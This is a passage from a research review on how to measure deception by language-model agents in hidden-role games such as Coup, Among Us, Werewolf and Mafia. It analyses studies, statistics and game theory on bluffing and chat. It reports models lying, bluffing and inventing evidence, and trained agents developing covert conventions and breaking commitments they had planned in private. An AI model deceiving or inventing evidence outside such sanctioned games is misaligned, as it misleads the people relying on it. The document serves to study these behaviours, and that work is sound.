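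Exact solutions would give us a better idea of how much a silent Spy could achieve. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) solves several versions of Avalon with up to six players. But its analysis includes a mediator who sends the players recommendations, so the solutions don't describe silent play.

### When honest players leave the same evidence

A Spy in Resistance has no innocent explanation for a failed mission, because loyal players can't cause one. Deception is easier for hidden players when bad luck can produce the same evidence as sabotage.

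Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) designed the game in *LieCraft* with this in mind. Five players each secretly choose to be a Cooperator or a Defector. In each round, they pass a hand of cards around, and each plays one card face down. The players then shuffle the five cards and turn them over. A Cooperator may find no helpful card in the hand and have to play a harmful one. The designers estimate that five Cooperators playing as well as possible will still produce three harmful cards in about 9% of missions. A lone Defector also needs three harmful cards to earn the sabotage bonus, so a successful saboteur can plausibly blame the cards.

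Olson and colleagues, however, classified the models' deception using only what the models wrote in discussion. Their four types were falsehood, omission, influence and shifting the blame. A Defector who slipped in three harmful cards and said nothing would have deceived the others without being counted. If the game were played without discussion, there would be nothing for this method to classify, although the sabotage could continue.

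### Moves that make a claim

In some games, the rules give a move a fixed meaning, so a player can lie by making it. In Coup, for example, each player starts with two face-down character cards, and most of the useful actions belong to a character. A player who takes three coins as tax is claiming to have a Duke, but doesn't need to have one. Anyone may challenge the claim, and then either the bluffer or the mistaken challenger loses a card.

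One bluff in Imran's games shows how little the chat can add. Another player tried to assassinate Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could block the attack only by claiming a Contessa it didn't have. In its private reasoning, it noted that the attacker had one card left and would be out of the game if a challenge failed. So it blocked, and announced in the discussion that it had a Contessa, which repeated the false claim it had already made by blocking.

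A claim made by an action can also persuade. In another game, GPT-5-mini worked out the chance that an opponent held an Ambassador. Three of the 11 cards it couldn't see were Ambassadors, and the opponent held two of the 11, which gives 27/55, or 49%. That figure ignores the fact that the opponent had just claimed the card. If players make this claim twice as often when they have the card as when they don't, the chance rises to

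(2 × 27) / (2 × 27 + 28) = 66%

A bluffer benefits from that increase as much as an honest player does.

Players still lied when they couldn't discuss the game. Imran reports that bluffs were 7.4% more likely to succeed without discussion, meaning that nobody challenged them, but it isn't clear whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points.

The explanations for the figure partly conflict. Imran suggests that discussion may have made models worse at judging risk, since they didn't bluff less often overall but their bluffs failed more often. Elsewhere, the study takes the larger number of failed bluffs as a sign that discussion made play more honest, although a failed bluff is still an attempt to deceive. The study also notes that games with discussion lasted a round or two longer. At one point it attributes this to less aggressive play with discussion, but at another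 it suggests the opposite, that players were more cautious without discussion.

A simpler explanation is that the models gave themselves away by talking. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes revealed its plans, and once told everyone that both of its cards were Assassins. Players also lost a larger share of challenges in games without discussion, as we would expect if discussion helped them tell true claims from false ones.

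The difference of 7.4 percentage points may be due to chance, however. If about half of all bluffs succeed, detecting a difference that size with 80% power takes roughly 720 bluffs in each condition. With the 53 games split evenly, that would be about 27 bluffs per game, and more if bluffs in the same game affect each other. Imran gives no margin of error for the difference. The finding that every model bluffed is firmer, and is to be expected when the rules reward bluffing.

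### What impostors do between meetings

The most detailed evidence about deceptive actions comes from MineAmongUs, the version of Among Us that Ahn and colleagues built in Minecraft. Two impostors and six crewmates move around a map. The crewmates win by completing their tasks or voting out both impostors. The impostors win if they equal or outnumber the surviving crewmates, or if time runs out.

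Two of the researchers went through 48 game logs and identified 23 kinds of deceptive act, 11 non-verbal and 12 verbal. A language model then applied these labels to the full set of games. In the main experiment on agent design, the researchers ran 192 matches with GPT-4.1-mini or Qwen3.6-27B in every seat, varying how the agents remembered, planned, reflected and were prompted. They correlated how often each kind of act occurred in a match with whether the impostors won. These are some of the results.

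| Act | Channel | Times labelled | Correlation with an impostor win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking for witnesses before a kill | Action | 618 | +0.43 |
| Fleeing after a kill | Action | 352 | +0.41 |
| Leaving a body unreported | Action | 187 | +0.27 |
| Turning a target's own words against them | Speech | 286 | +0.21 |
| Backing up the other impostor | Speech | 811 | +0.18 |
| Accusing a crewmate | Speech | 1,610 | +0.16 |
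| Inventing an alibi | Speech | 692 | −0.02 |
| Pretending to do a task | Action | 2,194 | −0.07 |

Ahn and colleagues conclude that non-verbal deception contributed more to impostor wins than verbal deception did. The gap is smaller when we compare whole groups of acts. Pursuit and killing correlated with winning at +0.29, and outright verbal falsehoods at +0.16. With 192 matches, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.15 to 0.41 and 0.02 to 0.29, so they overlap a good deal.

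All of this evidence is correlational, because the researchers never switched the chat off. In 35 of the 192 matches, nobody called a meeting, so nobody spoke, but those matches aren't a no-chat condition because whether a meeting took place depended on how the match was going.

The strongest correlation also has a more basic problem. The software that runs the agents makes an impostor look behind itself for witnesses before every kill, and calls off the kill if it sees one. Almost any completed kill could therefore get the label. The 618 labelled cases come to 3.2 per match, while impostors in the researchers' small pilot runs with the same two models made 3.0 and 3.4 kills per match. So the label may measure little more than the number of kills. Impostors need to get rid of four crewmates to draw level, so it isn't surprising that those who killed more also won more.

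Killing unseen may not count as deception, because it keeps the other players from learning the truth without necessarily giving them a false belief. Pretending to do a task is a much clearer case, but it had almost no correlation with winning in this experiment. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they label as deception may just be competent play.

Winning in MineAmongUs also had little to do with catching impostors. Crewmates won 105 of the 192 matches, but only seven of those by voting out the impostors. They won the other 98 by finishing their tasks first. The researchers also trained a small crewmate model on games that crewmates had won. Its win rate against one stronger impostor model rose from 13% to 50%, but the share of impostors it voted out stayed at 19%. These percentages are rough because each condition had only 16 games.

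Impostors can even hide too carefully. When the researchers raised GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort and had it play the impostors in 24 matches, its win rate fell from 58% to 21%. It kept postponing kills until nobody could see them, which gave the crewmates time to finish their tasks.

A second experiment, which compared 12 models, gives better evidence that some rely on actions and others on speech. Gemini-3-flash won 71% of its matches as the impostors, and 40% of its labelled acts involved pretending to be an ordinary crewmate. Kimi-K2.5 won 67%, and 43% of its labelled acts were verbal falsehoods. We might expect removing chat to hurt Kimi more, but nobody seems to have tested this.

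Pretending to do a task also looks more useful in this comparison. The three best impostor models did it 6.6 times as often as the three worst. But the correlation of +0.72 across those six models has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.97, and choosing only the best and worst models probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is.

The two channels, action and talk, also depend on each other. When the researchers restricted impostors to what they could see from their own position, the impostors lost track of their targets and made no kills in ten matches. In the five matches played by GPT-4.1-mini, there were no bodies to report and no meetings, so the impostors had no occasion to lie.

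### Agents that could communicate only by voting

*Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) removes language entirely from a similar game. Four Crewmates carry fuel cells to the centre of a two-dimensional map, while one Impostor tries to stop them with a short-range freezing beam. If a Crewmate sees someone get frozen, or if enough time passes, all the active players move to a voting room. The players are neural networks that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

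In each of ten runs, the researchers trained a fixed group of five agents together for a billion time steps. In three runs, the Crewmates came to win mainly by voting out the Impostor, and in two by delivering the fuel. In the other five, the Impostor won by freezing the Crewmates. Some Impostors learned to freeze only Crewmates who were alone, which left no witnesses.

During training, the agents also had to predict who the Impostor was. In the runs that the Crewmates ended up winning, these predictions became much more accurate early on. By the end, they were about equally accurate in all the runs. Kopparapu and colleagues attribute this to the Impostors improving too, but don't test that explanation directly. If it is right, the Impostors had learned to look more like Crewmates without using language.

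The Crewmates also needed a lot of help to learn from what they saw. When a standard training method was used, without the prediction task or access to players' roles during training, the Impostor ended up ahead in all ten runs. Because one agent always played the Impostor against the same four opponents, the Crewmates may have learned to recognise its habits rather than suspicious behaviour in general.

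### Votes and proposals are messages too

Kopparapu and colleagues describe voting as the only explicit form of communication in their game, but players can communicate a good deal through it. A voting phase lasts 25 time steps. At each step, every active player can vote for someone or abstain, and can see how everyone voted at the previous step. Only the votes at the final step count, so a player can accuse someone, watch how the others respond and then change its vote. Early votes carry no direct penalty, so an Impostor can use them to accuse a Crewmate as freely as it could in chat.

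Crewmates who worked in pairs during the task phase also tended to vote together. They may have followed each other's votes or seen the same thing while working together.

How much players can communicate by voting depends on when they see the votes. In Werewolf, villagers normally vote at the same time, so a vote can't influence anyone until the next day. Any clue in a Seer's first-day vote is therefore useful only to players who survive the night.

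Resistance and Avalon give players many more chances, because everyone votes in public on each proposed team. Each of the five rounds allows up to five proposals, so a full game can contain as many as 25 proposals and 125 votes. A leader who keeps leaving Ben off her teams signals that she doesn't trust him, as does a player who rejects every team that includes him. Spies can send the same signals, and may be able to turn suspicion on a loyal player just by refusing to work with them.

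The loyal side in Avalon also has a reason to mislead. One loyal player, Merlin, knows who the Spies are and can warn the others by voting against teams that include them. But if the loyal side completes three missions, one of the Spies, the Assassin, can still win the game for the Spies by correctly guessing who Merlin is. If Merlin's votes are too accurate, the Assassin will notice. Merlin may therefore do better by sometimes approving a team with a Spy on it, to pass for a player who doesn't know who the Spies are. This withholds some of the information that Merlin's votes would otherwise give.

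Removing chat thus rarely removes all communication. In SOCIALGYM, Spies won 70% of their silent games of Resistance. They may have earned trust through successful missions and cast suspicion with their votes, while the loyal players used votes to warn each other. Removing these signals too would require hiding some of the players' actions.

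## Is the game without chat still the same game?

Players who know that nobody will speak have reason to play differently from the first move. A killer doesn't have to worry that a witness will tell the others, and a villager who saw nothing can't count on hearing from someone who did. In Werewolf, a Seer who can't report her findings is less of a threat, so the werewolves have less reason to hunt for her. The difference in results between games with and without chat therefore combines the effect of what players say with the effect of these changes in play.

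A small invented game shows how much removing chat can matter. A killer can murder one of three innocent players now, in front of another, or wait for a moment when nobody is looking. If the killer waits, there is a 40% chance that the moment never comes. After a murder, the three survivors vote, and two votes banish a player. The killer succeeds if it murders someone and survives the vote.

After a witnessed murder, the killer and the witness vote for each other, and the third survivor decides the result. Without chat, the third survivor has to guess, so the killer succeeds half the time. With chat, if the third survivor believes the witness four times in five, the killer succeeds 20% of the time. After an unwitnessed murder, we assume that talk reveals nothing and each innocent player guesses between the other two. Both guess right one time in four, so a killer who waits succeeds 60% ×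 75% = 45% of the time.

| The killer's plan | Success with chat | Success without chat |
|---|---|---|
| Kill at once, in front of a witness | 20% | 50% |
| Wait for an unwitnessed kill | 45% | 45% |

A killer that adapts waits when there is chat and kills at once when there isn't, so its chat effect is 45% − 50% = −5 points. The chat effect is −30 points for a killer that always kills at once and zero for one that always waits. The third survivor is equally ready to believe a witness in all three cases. The adaptable killer loses only 5 points because it avoids leaving a witness, but a researcher who saw only that result could easily conclude that witnesses' reports hardly matter.

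The rules text for SOCIALGYM's silent games did not mention discussion, so players could know from the start that they would not talk. The 17-point difference that He and colleagues found in the werewolves' win rate may therefore come partly from changes in whom the werewolves killed or how the Witch used her potions.

### A Robber and two Werewolves

One Night Ultimate Werewolf is a short version of Werewolf with one night, one discussion and one vote. *Learning to Discuss Strategically* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed a three-player game with two Werewolves and a Robber, both with and without the discussion.

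At night, the Werewolves see each other, so they know that the third player is the Robber. The Robber may then switch cards with one of them. If it does, the Robber becomes a Werewolf, and the other player unknowingly joins the village side. All three then vote at once, and anyone with two votes dies. The village side wins if a Werewolf dies, and the Werewolves win if a villager dies. Each player's final card determines its side, and a player scores 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In Jin and colleagues' calculation, one vote each is a draw and scores 0.

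Jin and colleagues look for equilibria in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy and each player's beliefs are consistent with the others' strategies.

Their first theorem gives an equilibrium for the game without discussion. The Robber switches cards with one of the two Werewolves, chosen with equal probability, and votes for that player, while the original Werewolves vote for each other. The player who lost the Werewolf card gets two votes and dies as a villager, so the Robber always wins, for an expected payoff of 1. Each original Werewolf wins half the time, for an average of 0. If one of them voted for the Robber instead, its average would fall to −1/2, because its wins would become draws and its losses would remain losses.

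With discussion, the Robber can try to influence what the Werewolves believe about its night. Let α be the probability they give to "no switch" after the talk. In the equilibrium of the second theorem, each original Werewolf votes for the Robber with probability

q = 1/(2α) − 1

and otherwise for the other original Werewolf. The Robber loses if both vote for it, which has probability q². It draws if each player gets one vote, which has probability q(1 − q). Its expected payoff is therefore

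1 − q(1 − q) − 2q² = 1 − q − q² = 1 + 1/(2α) − 1/(4α²)

| Belief in "no switch" (α) | Chance that each Werewolf votes for the Robber | Robber's payoff with discussion | Difference from the silent payoff of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 25% | 0.69 | −0.31 |
| 1/3 | 50% | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 1/4 | 100% | −1 | −2 |

The formula applies only when α is between 1/4 and 1/2 and the Werewolves don't consider one of the two possible switches much more likely than the other. It also assumes both Werewolves hold the same beliefs. Jin and colleagues take those beliefs as given and solve only the vote. They don't derive what the Robber would have to say to produce a particular α, or explain why Werewolves who understand the Robber's incentives would believe it.

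In the table, the more the Werewolves believe that the Robber kept its card, the less often they vote for it, although that is when they would most like it dead. This happens because an equilibrium with random votes requires each Werewolf to vote in proportions that leave the other equally well off with either choice. A player who voted only on its suspicions would probably vote for the Robber more often as that belief grew.

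Within this equilibrium, the Robber does best by bringing α to 1/2, whatever it actually did at night. Its payoff is then 1, the same as in silence, so comparing its payoffs would show no effect of speech. Comparing the Werewolves' votes would show no effect either, because they vote for each other in both games. Only their beliefs differ. In silence they are certain that the Robber switched, but after the discussion they think it equally likely that it didn't. If it did switch, it has misled them a good deal without changing its payoff or their votes.

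At any lower α, the comparison would show that chat hurts the Robber. The Robber already wins every silent game, so skill at talking can only reduce the harm from chat. If a researcher ranked Robbers by their chat effects, even the best possible talker would score zero.

However, the theorems show that these equilibria exist, not that they are unique. The silent game has another equilibrium in which the Robber never switches, both Werewolves vote for the Robber, and the Robber always loses. Switching in secret would not help, because the Werewolves would still vote the Robber out and it would die as a Werewolf. The Robber's payoff without chat can therefore be 1 or −1, and even the sign of the chat effect may depend on which equilibrium the players reach.

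### When nobody should believe what they hear

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that don't bind the sender or directly reduce the sender's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, in which an informed sender advises a receiver whose decision affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reports only which interval the truth lies in.

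For example, suppose a seller knows that an object is worth between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and always wants the buyer's estimate to be 10 higher than the truth. The buyer can't trust an exact figure, because the seller would inflate it. But the seller can credibly say "low" for values under 30 and "high" for the rest, and the buyer will then estimate 15 or 65. If the object is worth exactly 30, the seller wants an estimate of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The seller therefore prefers to say "low" when the value is below 30 and "high" when it is above. Some information gets through because the seller's and buyer's interests partly agree.

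A cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) notes that this equilibrium always exists. If receivers ignore messages, senders have no reason to make them informative, so receivers have no reason to start listening. Jin and colleagues likewise note that the silent equilibria of their game survive discussion if everyone ignores it. So in theory, chat can always have zero effect, even in a game where it could have been useful.

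Hidden roles make babbling more likely, because innocent and guilty players want the same reaction from listeners. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result for a model in which every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate. If one message produced more cooperation than another, every type would send it, so it couldn't reveal the sender's type. The result holds for any finite number of rounds of talk. In Werewolf, players on both sides have reason to say "I am a villager", so the claim alone shouldn't change anyone's mind.

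Even so, villagers want to inform each other, and one player's statements can confirm or contradict another's. Whether that is enough to make public talk useful depends on details of the game.

### What talk is worth to players who make no mistakes

*Hidden-Role Games*, by Carminati and colleagues, defines separate equilibria for games with no communication, with only public messages, and with both public and private messages. In each case, the majority chooses its best joint strategy against a minority that knows that strategy. The value of the game is the majority's resulting payoff, which equals its chance of winning if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0.

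In one example, all players choose 0 or 1 at once, and the loyal players win only if everyone's choice matches, including the one hidden adversary's. With five players, they win 1 game in 16 without communication. Public messages don't improve this, because the adversary hears them too. It can pose as loyal until the talk ends and then choose whichever number is less likely to match. With private messages, the loyal players can leave out the player they suspect, and their chance of winning rises to 1 in 6.

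Public talk becomes useful if the players instead choose in turn and keep their choices secret. The loyal players can then wait until player 1 has chosen, after which player 2 announces a number for the rest to copy. If player 1 is the adversary, it can no longer react, and the numbers match half the time. The loyal players win at least 1 game in 10 this way.

Whether chat helps the majority can depend on the design of the cards. In one game, two loyal players and one adversary vote to elect one of the three, and the loyal majority wins if the elected player is loyal. If the loyal cards are identical, the majority can't win more than two games in three, and it can reach that rate in silence by always electing player 1. But if one loyal card says A and the other says B, public talk lets the majority win every time. Both loyal players announce their letters. If the adversary also claims A,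 the only player who said B must be loyal. Claiming B or claiming nothing doesn't help the adversary either.

Even for ideal players, how much chat helps the majority depends on who has already committed to a move and on what private information the loyal players can compare.

The paper's exact values for Resistance and Avalon all assume private messages, so they don't measure the effect of chat. In five-player Resistance, the loyal side wins 30% of games, and adding Avalon's Merlin raises this to 67%. Computing the value with only public messages is much harder, and the paper leaves open whether it can always be done in finite time.

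The 30% figure is still useful as a ceiling. Ideal loyal players could always ignore private channels, so losing those channels can't raise the win rate they can guarantee above 30%, either with public chat or in silence. In He and colleagues' Resistance games, the loyal side won 41% with chat. If the two versions have the same mission rules, the Spies must have made mistakes that ideal Spies would avoid. The loyal side won 30% without chat, but matching the theoretical value isn't evidence that anyone played perfectly. The measured 11-point effect of chat applies to these particular models, and part of it may come from Spies whose own messages hurt them.

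### Do language models adapt to silence?

There is little direct evidence on how models respond to the removal of chat. Models do change their behaviour when the rules reward something different. *When Agents Lie*, a study of three models in six games, found that GPT-5.2 broke its commitments in 96.7% of trials in one game and 15.3% in another (*When Agents Lie*, 2026). When models broke a commitment, they had usually described the break in their private plans beforehand. But a model that responds to a change in payoffs may still overlook the removal of chat.

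Jin and colleagues ran their three-player game with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, playing each version 30 times. They added up how much each player could gain by switching to its best strategy while the others kept theirs. The total is zero at equilibrium and was lower without discussion, so the models played closer to equilibrium when they couldn't talk.

Models can produce a low figure without having reasoned their way to the solution in the first theorem. Gemini's figures were lower than GPT-4's. Jin and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's two Werewolves more often both voting for the Robber, which left the Robber with no better response. That pattern resembles the equilibrium in which the Robber always loses. Both models are several generations old, so newer ones may behave differently.

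People don't follow cheap-talk theory closely either. According to *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), human senders reveal more than the theory predicts, and researchers are still studying whether language models do the same. Some human receivers also trust messages too much even when they know the sender's incentives, which *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) calls credulity. If models share these habits, their messages could have a larger effect than the theory predicts.

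In games with a killer, play up to the first murder can show whether removing chat changes how players act. Nobody in Hoodwinked speaks until the first murder, so any systematic difference up to that point between games with and without discussion must come from what the players expect. If killers understand that a witness can't tell anyone in a game without discussion, they should kill sooner and more often in front of a witness. O'Gara found that more advanced killers waited longer in games with discussion, but that comparison doesn't show whether the prospect of discussion made them wait. With about 100 first murders per condition, a researcher could reliably detect a rise in witnessed murders from 20% to about 38%, but not a much smaller one.

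### Training players to talk

Models that train on a game have more opportunity to fit their moves to its rules. Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained crewmates for a simplified Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. The crewmates were copies of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the training combined three signals:

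- a reward for winning and for completing tasks
- a listening signal, which trained each crewmate to predict the impostor before the discussion and after each message
- a speaking reward, equal to the change in the living crewmates' total belief in the true impostor after a message

Crewmates trained on all three signals won twice as often as those trained on the first alone. Every version could talk, so the presence of chat doesn't explain the difference. The listening signal accounted for most of the improvement, and crewmates also learned from it to draw conclusions from what they had seen, such as a murder. The speaking reward added relatively little. It didn't require honesty, and crewmates sometimes invented evidence to get the real impostor voted out.

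Training sometimes failed when all the crewmates learned together. Some crewmates learned to say nothing and vote out whoever spoke, since only the impostor did. Others learned to wait in the starting room, where they would either witness the murder or vote out the player who left. These crewmates won nearly every game in the first round of training.

Their silence served as a password that identified them to each other. *Hidden-Role Games* describes the same trick in theory. If the minority had to fix its strategy first, the loyal majority could all announce a secret phrase and identify each other at once. The paper therefore defines its equilibria so that the minority knows the majority's strategy. Sarkar and colleagues addressed the problem by keeping one crewmate's strategy fixed during training, so that the others couldn't rely on a shared convention. They then trained impostors and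 crewmates against each other repeatedly, and the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

If a researcher removed the chat from games between the silent crewmates and a talking impostor, the crewmates who relied on this convention would lose their only clue to the impostor's identity. Their win rate would probably fall sharply, even though they had never spoken and the impostor's messages had persuaded nobody.

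## Which added conditions separate deception from persuasion better?

Removing all chat removes both the werewolves' lies and the Seer's reports. Removing only some of the chat, or changing who reads it, can separate some of their effects, but each of these conditions has its own problems.

### Silencing only the minority

In one possible condition, only the werewolves can't speak. Comparing these games with ordinary ones should show what the werewolves' messages contribute when the villagers can still share facts and coordinate. But the villagers can then find the werewolves by noticing who never speaks.

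Giving the werewolves a neutral line such as "I have nothing to add" helps less than we might expect, because the line itself can be evidence that its sender is a werewolf. In six-player Werewolf, a villager who survives the first night faces four other players, two of whom are werewolves, so each has a 50% chance of being one. If innocent players send the neutral line in one turn out of five and werewolves send it every time, a single neutral line raises the chance that its sender is a werewolf to about 83%.

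It would be better to mute players at random, regardless of role, and to tell everyone that this is happening. If the program mutes each player independently with probability 1/2, a player's silence isn't evidence of their role. Both werewolves will be mute in about a quarter of the games and both able to speak in another quarter, so the researcher can compare the two groups.

The difference is the net effect of everything the werewolves say, in a village where about half the other players are silent too. This effect could be positive or negative. For example, the werewolves who followed GPT-5-mini's advice to call for probe votes would probably have done better if they had said nothing.

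### Allowing only factual reports

Another option is to let players share facts but not argue. Each player fills in a form, such as "I investigated ___ and found ___", and the program delivers it only if it matches the game record. Comparing this condition with silence shows how much the shared facts help, and comparing it with free chat shows the effect of everything else players say.

| Condition | Correct votes by the majority | Change from the row above |
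|---|---|---|
| Silence | 40% | – |
| Factual reports only | 62% | +22 points |
| Free chat | 55% | −7 points |

With only the first and last rows, we would conclude that chat helps the majority by 15 points. The middle row shows that shared facts raise the majority's result by 22 points and the rest of the talk lowers it by 7.

The minority's lies may not account for all of the 7-point gap, because free chat differs from the reports in other ways. Villagers can talk each other into honest mistakes, go along with a group they don't believe, or lose track of the evidence in a long discussion. Free chat may also bring out fewer facts than the forms do, which would lower accuracy even if nobody lied. A form prompts the Seer to report, whereas a Seer in free chat may keep quiet. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B, playing the equivalent role in a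 small Mafia game, never revealed that role in 69.9% of games.

Lies could also cost more than 7 points if honest argument and coordination win some of the loss back.

With one independent vote per game, detecting the 22-point gain with 80% power takes about 80 games per condition, while detecting the 7-point loss takes about 770.

Some existing designs come close to this condition. In AmongUs-X, Mirakhor's Among Us benchmark, each meeting opens with a Testimony stage, where players report where they were and what they saw but may not accuse anyone. Two stages of argument follow before the vote, so the official votes don't show how players would have voted on the testimony alone. A private practice vote after the Testimony stage would measure this with little extra effort.

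*Beyond Survival* rewrites recorded Werewolf dialogue as short evidence summaries that keep the claims, the votes and who said what, but drop commands and other instruction-like wording. Because the false claims remain, this tests how much the form of the dialogue misleads a model, rather than how much the lies do.

### Forbidding false statements

A rule against false statements could ruin a hidden-role game, because a villager could ask everyone, "Are you a werewolf?" and only the innocent players could say no. To avoid this, the rule would have to be limited to claims about events, and the program would have to check those claims.

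A ban on false statements might still leave a lot of deception. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us with Llama 3.2 in every seat and used Google's Gemini to label the dialogue. Gemini classed 91.2% of the deceptive utterances as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads while remaining technically true, and only 2.2% as falsification. If those labels are right, such a ban would hardly have affected these impostors.

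Fixed-form reports allow a cleaner test of lying. The program blocks false reports in one condition and allows them in the other, so a werewolf can pose as the Seer only in the second. The difference in voting accuracy between the two conditions measures the effect of allowing false reports, without anyone having to judge free text.

That effect includes lost trust as well as successful lies. Players who know that a report may be false might ignore the real Seer, even in a game where no werewolf lies.

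### Replaying one conversation to fresh voters

All the conditions so far change how the game unfolds. A replay avoids this by starting from a finished discussion. The researcher gives new copies of the voters their private information and the transcript, once intact and once with a werewolf's messages removed or replaced. Each vote takes one model call, compared with about 34 for a whole game in SOCIALGYM.

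The intact version is essential as a null test because votes change even when the transcript doesn't. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, saved 30 seven-player games of Werewolf at the start of each day and replayed the days with one speaker's wording changed. When they changed nothing, 14.2% of the other players' votes still differed from the original game.

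In the edited replays, the speaker made the same points in simpler or more complex language, or more or less politely. Neither change affected how much other players trusted the speaker. The share of votes that changed was about 4 percentage points higher with either simpler or more complex language than with a neutral paraphrase, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Wording alone therefore seems to have had little influence on DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, the only model that played these games.

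Replacing messages without changing their meaning is hard. Two of the researchers checked 49 of the politeness rewrites and agreed in only 63% of cases that the meaning was unchanged.

Removing messages causes a different problem, because other players have already responded to them. If a werewolf accuses Sally and a villager answers "I agree, Sally is suspicious", the accusation still reaches the voters after the researcher deletes the werewolf's message. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) found a similar redundancy in Among Us. When a vote rested on several interchangeable items from the voter's own observations, reasoning or memory, removing the most important item left the vote unchanged 99% of the time. If deleting a lie has no effect in a replay, the reason may therefore be only that another player repeated it.

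Continuing the game after the edit allows other players to respond to the new message, but reintroduces the noise of live play. Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026), in *MafiaScope*, tried this by giving a voter 20 different statements at the same point in a game and playing each version to the end. At one point, the villagers won three of the 20 games. We can't tell which statements helped, because each was played out only once and the speaker's vote could change along with the wording.

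### Scripting the opponents or fixing the night

Scripted opponents let researchers test one side at a time. If scripted villagers ignore the chat and vote only on evidence from actions, any difference between two models playing the werewolves must come from their actions rather than their lies. If a scripted werewolf tells the same lies in every game, differences between models playing the villagers come from how they handle those lies.

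The results then depend on the script. Even the crudest lie would work on villagers programmed to believe every Seer claim, while all spoken deception would be useless if they were programmed to believe none. Scripted agents can still play well. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) reports that in Secret Hitler, rule-based agents matched expert human votes 86.7% of the time, compared with 59.7% for Llama 3.1 70B, now an old model. But scripted agents can be persuaded only in ways their programmers foresaw.

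In Costa and Vicente's game, Mini-Mafia, language models play every role, but their night actions are fixed. The game has one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. The mafioso always kills a randomly chosen villager, and the detective always investigates the mafioso. The three survivors then talk for two rounds and vote once. The mafioso therefore can't win by choosing its victim well.

Costa and Vicente model the mafioso's chance of winning, p, as

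ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If m equals d, or if v is zero, the mafioso wins half the time. The mafioso won 35% of all 14,000 games, which corresponds to v × (m − d) = −0.6. Doubling v would lower the figure to 23%.

The separate scores show differences that one win rate would hide. Among the ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, Grok 3 Mini was the best villager, with 85.7% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 50.6%, no better than chance. GPT-5 Mini was the best detective and revealed its finding in the first round in 99.8% of games. After being fitted to part of the data, the formula predicted the rest with 77% less error than always guessing 50%. It was least accurate where the mafioso was very likely to win.

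The score m measures how well a mafioso competes for the villager's vote. Since the mafioso has to defend a false claim of innocence, m is a closer measure of deceptive skill than a win rate in ordinary Werewolf is. But m is only a relative score. Adding the same number to every m and every d leaves the predictions unchanged, so we can't tell from the scores whether all the models deceive well or all deceive badly.

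We can calculate the reference point that a silent condition would provide. The villager would have to guess between the other two players, and so would the mafioso, who doesn't know which of them is the detective. The three-player vote is the same as in the earlier example of a silent Detective, so the mafioso would win 5/12 of games, or 42%. Talk therefore seems to have lowered the mafioso's average win rate by about 6 points.

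Mini-Mafia also provides good evidence of persuasion, because it randomized the speaking order. Mafiosos who spoke last had a win rate 6 percentage points higher than mafiosos overall, and the same comparison for detectives showed a 7-point increase. Speaking last helped the mafioso, who was defending a lie, about as much as it helped the detective, who had the truth.

### Hiding actions as well as words

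To study deception by action, a researcher can cross chat with the visibility of actions. Players play with and without chat, and in each case they see either how everyone voted or only who was exiled. The quantity of interest is

interaction = chat effect with public votes − chat effect with secret votes

If we measure the majority's accuracy, a positive interaction means that chat helps more when players can check what others say against how they vote. A negative interaction suggests that chat partly replaces the information in the votes.

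Secret votes remove both a way for werewolves to earn trust and honest evidence for villagers, so the interaction can't isolate deception either. Hiding some actions also breaks the game. When impostors in MineAmongUs could see only from their own position, they made no kills. The design also needs more than 3,100 games to detect a 10-point interaction.

### Asking players what they believe

A changed vote doesn't show that a player came to believe something false. In AmongUs-X, Mirakhor measures beliefs more directly by asking each player for the probability that each other player is an impostor, once before anyone speaks in a meeting and again just before the vote.

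Eight metrics come from these answers, the players' voting intentions and the game record. Detection accuracy is the average squared difference between a player's probabilities and the truth, so zero is perfect. Deceptive efficacy is the fall in crewmates' suspicion of an impostor over a meeting:

ΔS = average of (suspicion before − suspicion after)

Another metric, alibi grounding, compares the rooms a player claims to have visited with the rooms it did visit. The remaining metrics measure influence on voting intentions, changes in belief, agreement within a side, coordination, and progress combined with survival. The influence metric compares the other players' voting intentions before and after the whole meeting, so everyone who spoke gets much the same score.

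When each model played against copies of itself, all 21 had a negative average ΔS, from −0.005 to −0.167, meaning that crewmates suspected the impostors more after talking to them. Yet impostors won about 26% of these games. (The thesis also gives 33%, which doesn't match its table.) Mirakhor concludes that impostors win by killing and surviving rather than by changing beliefs. That would also explain why impostors' ratings in games between different models were only weakly related to deception. Three rating systems based on wins correlated more strongly with survival, at 0.47 to 0.56.

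ΔS includes the effect of what everyone else said, so the negative scores don't show that the impostors' lies failed. Suppose crewmates suspect an impostor at 30% before a meeting. A witness's report alone would raise this to 60%, but the impostor's false alibi limits it to 45%. The impostor scores −0.15, even though its lie halved the increase in suspicion.

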